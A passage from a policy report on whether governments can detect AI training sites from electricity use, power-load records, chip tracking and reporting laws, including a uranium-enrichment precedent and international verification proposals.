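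*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) provides the main evidence on scale, from experiments comparing the transformer, the design behind modern language models, with the older LSTM. As Ho describes the results, the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10<sup>16</sup>. Extrapolating to 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP gives a total gain of more than 20,000-fold from all the innovations studied, most of it from two of them. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) describes a similar breakdown for 2012 to 2023, in which changes that depend on scale account for a 2,700-fold gain and everything else for only 2.6-fold, or 9% a year.

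This suggests that a developer with a shrinking site would make slower progress than the leading companies, which were increasing their computing as their methods improved. If methods cut the FLOP needed by only 9% a year, it would be nearly eight years before the 255 MW run could be done with 10 MW. But the small site would keep the gains that earlier large runs revealed. A 100-day run on 10 MW of H100s performs about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, far more than any experiment in the study. The experiments stopped at 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP, so the result for 10<sup>23</sup> is itself extrapolated across five orders of magnitude.

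Better data could help a small developer even more, especially if it can train its model on the outputs of someone else's, a method called distillation. Ho gives the example of DistilBERT, a small language model that kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the computing. At 3% of the computing, the 255 MW run would need less than 8 MW. DistilBERT is far too small to show that this would work for a leading model today, and somebody had to train the teacher first. Still, it helps explain why catching up to an existing level of capability, which is what MIRI's rate of 60 measures, can take much less computing than getting there first.

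The middle rows of the table therefore seem the most reasonable for a developer trying to reproduce a known capability. In those rows, the power needed falls to 10 MW one to four years after the original run. A developer trying to do something new at a small site would probably have to wait longer.

### A fixed capability and the largest runs

All of these waits apply to a model of fixed capability, but the power needed for the largest runs is rising. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) puts growth in computing for leading language models at five times a year since 2020. If hardware becomes 1.4 times as efficient and runs become 1.4 times as long each year, the power needed grows by 5 ÷ (1.4 × 1.4), or about 2.6 times a year. Epoch AI directly measured the historical growth in power at 2.2 times a year.

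Algorithmic progress doesn't slow the growth in power demand much, because developers use the savings to train better models rather than to build smaller sites. Epoch AI expects the power used by the largest training runs to grow by a factor of 2.2 to 2.9 each year and reach 4 to 16 GW by 2030, if companies can supply that much. Runs can't keep getting longer at the old rate, which could make power demand grow faster or computing grow more slowly.

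The two trends diverge quickly. Suppose the 255 MW run is among the largest of its time. If the power needed for the largest run grows 2.2 times a year, it would reach 2.7 GW three years later. By then, at Ho's rate, a developer could match the original model with less than 0.1 MW. A statement about "AI getting more efficient" could refer to either trend, but they have opposite implications for electricity records.

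A government that wants early notice that someone is about to train the largest model yet, or that mainly wants to know which companies lead the field, should care about the largest runs. The power these runs need makes them easier to find each year, and algorithmic progress isn't a reason to stop looking for them.

If a government wants to stop anyone from ever building a model with a particular dangerous ability, electricity records become less useful every year, because training a model with that ability takes less and less computing. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) argues that governments would have to keep lowering the amount of computing that triggers controls. If progress continued unchecked, a single consumer graphics chip could eventually be enough to train such a model, and controls based on computing would probably fail. He considers algorithmic progress almost impossible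 to reverse, since nobody can make researchers forget a better method.

A law that bans runs above a fixed number of FLOP is a third case. Better algorithms don't reduce the electricity needed to reach that number, so only hardware and duration matter. But they do increase what a developer can achieve without reaching it. Koopmanschap and Barten list the limits in several proposed international agreements, which the formula converts into power for a 100-day run on H100s:

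- 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP, the limit for a ban in two proposals: 510 MW
- 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, a ban in one proposal and a licensing requirement in two: 5 MW
- 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, a ban in another: 0.5 MW
- 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, where that last proposal would start monitoring: 0.005 MW

The last figure is 5 kilowatts, about what three H100s need. Only a run at the highest limit would require a site that analysts can reliably find from its electricity use and appearance. At the other three limits, hardware is already efficient enough for the site to escape notice, and enforcement would have to depend on chip tracking, inspections or informants.

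### Spreading the work over several sites

The largest training runs may eventually need more power than any single site can supply. Ostrovsky notes that the largest American power plant can generate about 7 GW, while leading runs could need 10 GW by the end of the decade. Developers could link several data centers by fiber-optic cable, and Google DeepMind has already trained models across more than one campus. Epoch AI describes how a 10 GW run could use a dozen sites thousands of kilometers apart, though it expects developers to build multi-gigawatt sites first.

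Spreading the work wouldn't hide a run of that size, because each of the twelve sites would average more than 800 MW. Spreading matters more when training to a fixed capability, because efficiency gains have already reduced the total power needed and each site needs only part of it. It doesn't reduce the project's total electricity use or the number of chips it needs. But an analyst would have to show that several unremarkable sites are part of the same project, and load requests or air permits can't show that unless they list a common owner, supplier or contact.

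### Could a new kind of chip cause a sudden jump?

*Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) estimates, with wide error margins, that the most efficient possible conventional (CMOS) chip would do about 200 times as much work per joule as the chips of that time. If the rest of the site improved equally, a 200-fold gain would reduce the 255 MW run to about 1.3 MW. With efficiency improving 1.4-fold a year, that gain would take nearly 16 years. Getting below 1 MW through hardware alone would therefore probably require something other than conventional chips.

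Claims about new hardware often concern inference, which is easier than training. Inference can often work with low precision, whereas training has to make tiny adjustments, store intermediate results and move large quantities of data between chips. NVIDIA's *Scaling Token Factory Revenue and AI Efficiency by Maximizing Performance per Watt* claims that Blackwell chips running the DeepSeek-R1 model deliver up to 50 times more inference per megawatt than the H100's generation. A 50-fold gain in training would bring the example run down to 5 MW. But in Abilene, the rated training speed per watt of the B200, a Blackwell chip, is only about 1.8 times the H100's.

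Five other technologies could in principle improve efficiency more, but the published results for each are much weaker for training than for individual components or small tasks.

**Optical computing** uses light to multiply numbers. In 2025 the American company Lightmatter reported in *Nature* that its optical processor ran existing image and language models with nearly the accuracy of an electronic chip. It performed 65.5 trillion operations per second on about 80 watts, or 0.8 trillion per watt, less than the H100's rated 1.4 trillion. Researchers working with the French company LightOn have used an optical device to help train a language model with more than a billion parameters (adjustable numbers). The device did only one step, multiplying error signals by fixed random numbers, and electronic chips did the rest. This is the closest any of the five has come to training a modern language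 model, but it doesn't show that a whole training site could save much power.

**Analog in-memory computing** stores a model's parameters as electrical properties of memory cells and does the multiplication inside the memory. This saves much of the energy that ordinary chips use to move parameters between memory and processor. In 2023 IBM researchers reported a chip with 35 million such cells that performed up to 12.4 trillion operations per second per watt on speech recognition, over four times the H100's rated efficiency at 8-bit arithmetic. They had trained the model on conventional hardware and copied it to the chip. Training on the chip is harder because the cells change by slightly unpredictable amounts and can wear out.

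**Neuromorphic chips** imitate some features of the brain, especially by using power only when a signal arrives. Intel's Hala Point, a research system from 2024, has 1,152 of these chips and uses at most 2.6 kW. Intel reported that it performed up to 15 trillion 8-bit operations per second per watt, partly because the networks it ran had most of their connections removed. Researchers have trained small networks on neuromorphic chips, but large language models use dense calculations that benefit much less from this design.

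**Superconducting circuits** carry current without resistance and can switch with very little energy. They must stay at about 4 degrees Celsius above absolute zero, where a refrigerator needs several hundred watts to remove each watt of heat. In 2021 researchers at Yokohama National University presented a superconducting microprocessor and estimated that its technology could be about 80 times as efficient as conventional chips, even including the energy used for cooling. At that efficiency, the example run would need about 3 MW. But the processor handled 4-bit numbers and had about 20,000 switching elements, while an H100 has 80 billion transistors and much more memory than anyone has built with superconducting circuits.

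**Reversible computing** is designed to recover the energy of each operation instead of releasing it as heat. In theory, this avoids the minimum energy needed to erase information, which limits ordinary chips. The startup Vaire Computing has produced test circuits that recover some of their energy, and it has spoken of an eventual efficiency gain of about 4,000 times. Of the promised gains mentioned here, only this one would bring the run below 0.1 MW, but the technology is also the furthest from a working AI chip.

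So none of the five has publicly trained a model at close to the scale of the example run. A government could be ahead in secret, but it would also need to manufacture the new chips in large numbers and write software for them. Barnett notes that new ways of manufacturing semiconductors have historically taken decades to mature. Optical and analog designs could arrive sooner because companies can make many of their parts in existing chip factories. In that case, monitoring those factories would be more likely to reveal the change than monitoring electricity use.

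### The uranium precedent

Intelligence agencies have lost a signal of this kind before. Henry Lowenhaupt of the CIA described the signal in *The Decryption of a Picture* (1967), an article for the agency's internal journal. In 1958 Charles Reeves, an electrical engineer from Boston Edison, showed him a photograph in the Soviet magazine *Ogonyok* of the Urals power grid's control room, with a diagram of the network on the wall. The two men worked out which power stations and lines the diagram represented, using newspaper articles, other photographs and reports from returning prisoners of war. They could then estimate how much electricity reached the secret uranium enrichment plant at Verkh-Neyvinsk, and so roughly how much uranium it could enrich.

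This worked because the plant used gaseous diffusion, which takes a huge amount of electricity. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the type of uranium that sustains a nuclear chain reaction. A diffusion plant does this by using electric compressors to pump uranium gas through thousands of porous barriers. The process uses about 2,500 kilowatt-hours for each separative work unit, the standard measure of enrichment. A centrifuge plant, which spins the gas instead, needs only about 50.

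Around 5,000 of these units can produce enough highly enriched uranium for one simple bomb. Spread over a year, that much enrichment takes an average of 1.4 MW by diffusion and about 0.03 MW by centrifuge. The Soviet Union started building industrial centrifuge plants in the early 1960s. Anyone who still estimated a plant's capacity from its electricity use at the rate for diffusion could then have underestimated it by a factor of 50.

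Later centrifuge plants became public in other ways. An Iranian opposition group revealed the Natanz plant in 2002, and the American, British and French governments exposed the Fordow plant in 2009. Public accounts of both cases emphasize informants, other intelligence and construction work, and do not suggest that electricity use was the decisive clue.

The comparison suggests that analysts should keep checking which technology a site uses, because they can infer little from its electricity use alone. But AI hardware has no proven equivalent of the centrifuge. The Soviet engineers switched to a method that did the same job with a fiftieth of the power, while AI chips have improved in smaller steps. Engineers can also build centrifuges in ordinary workshops, but advanced chips come from a handful of factories that other governments can watch.

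Demand for AI training also differs from demand for enrichment. A bomb requires a fixed amount of enrichment, so a more efficient plant can be smaller. AI companies have so far used every efficiency gain to train larger models, and a company with a chip fifty times more efficient would probably do the same. A government that only wanted to reach a forbidden capability might stop there and keep its site small, which would make the comparison with enrichment more apt.

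In that case, algorithmic progress could make training sites harder to detect than the centrifuge made enrichment plants. A country had to build thousands of centrifuges and buy special materials for them, which gave others a chance to notice. A better training method can spread as a published paper and run on chips the developer already owns. After training, the developer can also copy the model to other computers and switch off the site, while a country that wants more enriched uranium has to keep its plant running.

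## Could governments use these records to find unsupervised training sites?

A government can go beyond the satellite images and county websites that Epoch AI uses. It can order a utility to name the customer behind a 200 MW load, ask the customer what the site is for, and seek a warrant if the answer makes no sense. It could therefore find most large unsupervised sites, meaning those where neither a cloud provider nor a regulator checks who trains models. Most of the necessary records already exist, but they are scattered among many offices, and the law often limits how officials may use them.

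### What officials know and the public doesn't

The Texas audit of data centers shows how much more a government can learn than the public. ERCOT, the grid operator, sent the developers of more than 400 projects a survey of over 250 questions, and 95% of the projects responded. It then asked for permission to publish each project's energy and water use, noise levels and coordinates. By December 3, only six projects had said they were open to publication, according to KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026). ERCOT now plans to ask for the county instead of coordinates, since developers seemed worried about revealing exact locations. The state will publish totals, but it won't name the projects that declined.

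Harvard-led researchers verified 142 large data centers in Virginia and estimated that they used about 15% of the electricity sold in the state. Dominion Energy, the state's largest seller, put data centers at 28% of its own Virginia sales, according to Grist's *Data centers’ electricity use is soaring*. The two figures cover different areas and the study left out smaller sites, but Dominion also has the advantage of meter readings. The federal government has no such figures, since its surveys of utilities generally sort customers only into residential, commercial, industrial and transportation.

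No single office has all the information. The utility knows the contracted load and the name on the account, but if that name is a landlord's, it may not know who the tenant is. The permit office knows about the generators, and the chip seller knows who bought the chips. None of them is required to find out whether anyone is training a model.

### A possible procedure

A government could combine these records in five steps:

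1. Utilities tell one agency about every new load above a cutoff when the customer signs a service agreement. They give the location, contracted load, start date and ultimate owner. Permit offices and gas suppliers do the same for on-site power plants.
2. The agency compares these reports with a list of sites it already knows, such as smelters, chip factories and declared data centers.
3. It sends the remaining owners a short questionnaire about what the site is for. If it is a data center, the agency asks who owns the chips, how many there are of each type, and who will use them. Landlords must pass these questions on to their tenants.
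4. The agency checks the answers against chip sales, air permits and satellite images.
5. It inspects a site only if the owner refuses to answer or the answers conflict with the other evidence.

Suppose the owner of our 200 MW example site is a newly formed company that matches nothing on the agency's list. When the agency asks about the site, the company says an AI developer is renting the building, and the developer declares 100,000 H100s. That many chips need about 186 MW, which is consistent with the site's 200 MW. If the developer had declared 20,000, the chips would need only 37 MW, and the agency would ask what the rest of the power was for.

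Reporting should start with the service agreement because many earlier requests are for projects that nobody will build. An agreement usually comes one to two years before the site opens, which gives the agency time to ask questions. The agency would also need a yearly update, since a new tenant can take over the chips without changing the site's electricity use.

Gas suppliers could help governments find sites like the one in Southaven, Mississippi, where state regulators held that turbines on trailers needed no air permit. A 50 MW site running on gas turbines at 70% of capacity would burn about 8 million cubic feet of gas a day, and its supplier would almost certainly notice.

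To inspect a site, American inspectors would generally need the owner's consent or a warrant. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the Supreme Court applied this rule to workplace safety inspections. It also held that inspectors can get a warrant without the kind of evidence police need for a criminal search, and that a neutral plan for choosing sites can be enough. A written rule for when an unanswered questionnaire leads to an inspection might therefore help the agency get warrants.

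### Where to set the cutoff

The table converts five existing or proposed cutoffs into numbers of H100s, using the earlier figures of 1.86 kW per chip for the whole site and 1.43 kW for IT power alone. The last column shows how long that many chips would take to perform 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP at 40% of their peak 16-bit speed.

| Cutoff | Where it comes from | H100s at the cutoff | Time for 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP |
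|---|---|---|---|
| 75 MW | Texas large-load law | 40,000 | 73 days |
| 50 MW | FERC's suggestion and PJM's proposed registry | 27,000 | 109 days |
| 20 MW | Customer-protection rules in a Senate bill | 11,000 | 9 months |
| 1 MW of IT power | Proposed federal energy survey | 700 | 11 years |
| 0.5 MW of IT power | EU energy reporting | 350 | 23 years |

If a government cares about runs above 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP and assumes that developers won't train for longer than nine months, 20 MW is about the right cutoff for H100s. But that is already too high for newer hardware. B200s using 8-bit arithmetic are about 3.6 times as efficient, so a site of less than 6 MW could do the same run in nine months. The agency would have to lower its cutoff every few years and deal with a larger number of ordinary businesses each time.

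A cutoff for single sites also misses a training run that a developer spreads over many small ones. The Senate's permitting bill, the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA), has a better definition in its rules for protecting other electricity customers. Legal 500's *BAAJA Blast Part 3* (2026) explains that a load counts if it reaches 20 MW at one site or across several sites under common ownership or control. Phased projects count at their expected full size. The same definition would cover four linked 5 MW sites if the agency could identify who controlled the shell companies that owned them.

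### Workload and false alarms

Checking large sites seems manageable. Tom's Hardware's *403 hyperscale US data centers used staggering 82 Terawatts of electricity* reports that a Harvard-led study started with 675 candidate sites from a commercial database and confirmed 403, with a median capacity of 36 MW. So at most about 200 of them were above 50 MW. The study's data end in April 2025, and companies have built a lot since then, but the number of large sites is probably still in the hundreds.

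Suppose utilities report 600 loads above 50 MW, including factories, and the agency recognizes 400 of them. It would send questionnaires to the other 200. If each answer took three days of staff time to check, the work would take 600 days, or less than three staff-years. If one answer in ten raised doubts, investigators would have 20 sites to look at more closely and might need to inspect only a few. With a 1 MW cutoff, utilities might report 50,000 loads. In the same proportions, the agency would send nearly 17,000 questionnaires, spend more than 200 staff-years checking the answers, and find about 1,700 of them doubtful. All of these numbers except the cutoffs are invented, but they show why an agency might prefer to begin with the largest loads.

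Unsupervised training sites are rare, so most doubtful answers would probably have innocent explanations. False alarms are tolerable if the government starts with a letter, because answering it takes a factory owner a few hours. Going straight to a raid is riskier. In 2021, police in the West Midlands of England raided an industrial unit they suspected was a cannabis farm, partly because a drone had detected a lot of heat. They instead found about 100 computers mining Bitcoin with stolen electricity.

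The procedure is weaker against an owner who lies convincingly. A company could declare a training site as an ordinary cloud data center, and its electricity use would be consistent with that description. The agency would then need chip sales records or an inspection to discover the lie.

### The American duty to report computing clusters

In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 told the Commerce Department to require anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster to report it, including its location and total computing power. This requirement would have covered developers that cloud customer screening misses because they own their machines.

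The Bureau of Industry and Security's proposed rule, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), would have required companies to report every quarter, including on their plans for the next six months. Akin Gump's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters* gives the reporting thresholds as 10<sup>26</sup> operations for a model and, for a cluster, 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second with connections of at least 300 gigabits per second.

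About 50,500 H100s have a peak speed of 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second at 8-bit precision and need about 94 MW. Two-fifths of a building in Abilene has the same peak speed and needs about 57 MW. A list of loads above 50 MW would therefore have been a good way to check whether owners of clusters this fast had reported them.

President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and no final rule seems to have followed. Steptoe's *BIS Proposes New Reporting Requirements for Advanced AI Models and Computing Clusters* notes that the proposal also relied on the Defense Production Act, which Congress renews periodically. As long as that law remains in force, a later president could try again without a new statute, though companies might challenge this use of it in court.

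Recent state laws on frontier AI, such as California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, apply to companies that train models with more than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, whether or not they own the computers they use. But states rely largely on developers to recognize that the law covers them. Electricity records could help a state notice a developer that had not come forward.

### Energy surveys and other reporting laws

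The US Energy Information Administration (EIA) has been trying to survey this kind of load for almost three years. In early 2024 it obtained emergency approval for a mandatory survey of cryptocurrency miners. An industry group and Riot Platforms, which owns the big mine in Rockdale, sued, arguing that no emergency justified skipping the usual public comments. A federal judge temporarily blocked the survey, and the EIA dropped it and agreed to destroy the answers it had received.

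The EIA has been more careful with data centers. In a March 2026 letter, Senator Elizabeth Warren's office cited a 1974 law that lets the agency demand information from major energy users. EIA (2026) replied that it would start with voluntary pilot surveys, which included questions about on-site generation and servers, and then develop a mandatory survey. On November 27 it proposed an annual survey of every data center with at least 1 MW of IT capacity. It expects 1,400 responses a year, averaging 8.7 hours each, according to Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026). The notice doesn't specify whether owners will have to respond. Comments are open until January 26, 2027.

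Even a mandatory survey couldn't supply data for the procedure above. The EIA plans to collect the data under a 2018 confidentiality law for official statistics, which bars officials from using an identifiable company's answers for enforcement. An employee who discloses them can go to prison for up to five years. Using the survey to look for suspects would probably require changing the law, and it might make the statistics worse because these protections encourage honest answers. The survey could still help indirectly. If it showed that a state's data centers used far more power than the agency's list could explain, the agency would know to search that state more closely.

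BAAJA would also require new reporting on data center loads. A Taiwanese news report, 商傳媒's *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026), describes this as a change to Form 861, the EIA's survey of utilities, and says Congress passed the bill on December 1. That would be quick, since the Senate was still considering it in November. The president would still have to sign it.

PJM's proposed registry of loads of 50 MW or more is the closest thing to a ready-made list for the first step. 商傳媒 reports that FERC has approved a registry of this kind, but that is hard to reconcile with PJM's timetable. PJM filed its proposal only on November 16 and, according to The Vanguard USA, asked for a 60-day comment period. The registry would cover only PJM's region, so a federal agency would have to collect its own reports elsewhere.

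The EU already has a reporting requirement with a much lower cutoff. Since 2024, owners and operators of data centers with at least 500 kW of installed IT power have had to report on energy, water, waste heat and other matters to a European database. They must also say whether a company runs the site for itself or houses other companies' machines, which helps in finding private training sites. But they don't have to reveal whether anyone is training AI models. The rules also exempt data centers that serve only defense or civil protection, and the public sees only totals. A European AI regulator would need legal access to the individual reports before it could match them to developers.

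Lawmakers in several US states have proposed limits on the nondisclosure agreements that developers ask local officials to sign. These limits would help residents and journalists learn who is behind a project before a vote. They would matter less to a national agency that could demand the owner's name directly, though local officials might volunteer information more readily if they hadn't promised to keep quiet.

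### Objections

Companies can reasonably object that a load report reveals trade secrets, since a competitor who knows when a developer will have another 200 MW can guess when its next model might arrive. This is a strong argument against publishing every report immediately, but a weaker one against giving reports to an agency that must keep them confidential. Companies already give governments sensitive information for taxes, permits and statistics.

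Claims of secrecy can also fail in court. Business Insider sued for data centers' water records in Denver and Colorado Springs and won. Both cities get their water from public utilities, which are covered by Colorado's open-records law. Such laws usually don't cover private electric companies. The cases therefore suggest that the public can sometimes see resource use at individual sites, but they are weaker evidence that all utility records will become public.

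Grid security is a more serious concern because a list of the largest loads and their substations could help someone plan an attack. Grid operators need much of this information anyway, since a large data center that suddenly disconnects can disturb the grid. The Vanguard USA reports that PJM proposed rules for how large computing loads should behave during disturbances after an incident on July 22, 2026. NERC, which sets reliability standards for the North American grid, has proposed standards for computing loads of 50 MW or more connected at 100 kilovolts or above. But giving the records to another agency creates a second copy that could be stolen. The matching agency could reduce this risk by storing locations and owners without the engineering details.

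Privacy law matters more if officials want meter readings. In *Naperville Smart Meter Awareness v. City of Naperville* (2018), a federal appeals court ruled that a city-owned utility in Illinois conducted a search under the Constitution by recording homes' electricity use every 15 minutes, because the readings could reveal what people were doing indoors. The court found the search reasonable since the city wanted to run its grid, not to prosecute anyone, but warned that more frequent readings or easier access for police could change the result.

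A data center has a weaker privacy claim than a home, and a cutoff of even 1 MW would exclude almost all homes. The first four steps of the procedure need only contracts and other business records. But detecting the rhythm of a training run takes about two meter readings a second, 1,800 times as many as in Naperville, and the readings would be used for enforcement. An agency would face less legal risk if it used a meter this fast only at declared training sites, under a law written for that purpose, or with a warrant.

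The hardest objection to answer is that the government would be watching ordinary industry to find a few AI developers. A smelter's owner would have to trust the agency not to pass the owner's expansion plans to tax officials or trade negotiators. The law could limit the agency to one purpose and require it to delete files on sites found to be unrelated to AI, but a later government could loosen those limits. A high cutoff would intrude on fewer companies but would miss smaller training sites.

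### Power monitoring in international agreements

This procedure depends on utilities obeying the government that is searching for the site. Under an international agreement, the government that controls the utilities may be the one hiding the site. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that power monitoring needs the utility's cooperation and that a site with off-grid power can avoid monitoring. Of the eight proposals they compared for verifying or enforcing international AI agreements, five include power monitoring to find hidden sites and seven include a registry of chip locations.

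Wasil and colleagues treat energy monitoring as a method a country can use without the permission of the country being monitored. As a precedent, they cite economists who compared China's reported growth with its energy consumption and suspected that officials were exaggerating the growth. That comparison could reveal a discrepancy across a whole economy, but it couldn't locate a single building. They therefore combine energy monitoring with satellite images, whistleblowers, customs data, chip tracking and inspections. These could include challenge inspections, which chemical weapons inspectors can already carry out at short notice when one country suspects another of cheating.

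In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker and colleagues propose using power meters to check declared data centers rather than to find undeclared ones. The meters would be installed inside the data center, close to the chips, to help check whether the owner has reported all of the computing. The owner would declare every job, and inspectors would rerun some of them on trusted machines to confirm what they were and how much computing they took. The meters would provide an estimate of the total computing, and if the declared jobs added up to less, some of it would be unexplained.

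At a site this large, even a small gap between declared and actual computing could hide a large training run. In six weeks, 100,000 H100s provide about 100 million chip-hours. If the declared jobs account for 90% of them, the remaining 10 million would be enough for a run of about 1.4 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP at 40% of peak speed, which is above the limit of 10<sup>25</sup> in one of the proposed agreements. Baker and colleagues think that accurate accounting might require a sensor for every chip, which would mean millions of sensors in all. One sensor per rack would be cheaper but leave a larger margin of error.

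Meters in declared data centers provide no information about undeclared ones. To find those, Baker and colleagues rely mainly on whistleblowers, interviews, intelligence agencies and records of each chip's movements. They consider satellite images and inspections of suspected sites only supplementary, because a determined government could evade them. But hiding a data center can create new witnesses. For example, a government that wanted an underwater data center might have to hire one of the few companies that have built them.

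Scher and Thiergart are more skeptical about using electricity to search for hidden sites, because a state could power a cluster of 5,000 chips without attracting much attention. They note that the reactors on American naval vessels each produce tens to hundreds of megawatts of electricity. They also argue that a requirement to declare every data center above about 5 MW would cover many with no AI chips and some that run classified government networks. A country might refuse to let foreign inspectors into those even if it had nothing to hide.

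They accept that a focus on data centers may be enough for domestic rules, where the regulated company is much weaker than the state. This seems right for the procedure above. A company can use shell companies and bring in its own turbines, but it can't order the utility, the gas supplier and the county to lie for it.

Chip tracking has an advantage over these records for finding small sites because it doesn't depend on how conspicuous the building is. Koopmanschap and Barten expect tracking to keep working as sites shrink, although thieves would need to divert fewer chips to build a useful cluster.

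Tracking new chips doesn't locate the ones that companies already have. Koopmanschap and Barten think about a million existing AI chips may have owners that researchers can't identify, enough for 200 clusters of 5,000 chips. Countries that signed an agreement would have to look for those chips when it took effect, and utility and permit records would be most useful then. If the tracking worked, no new chips could reach hidden sites, so the countries wouldn't have to keep repeating the search.
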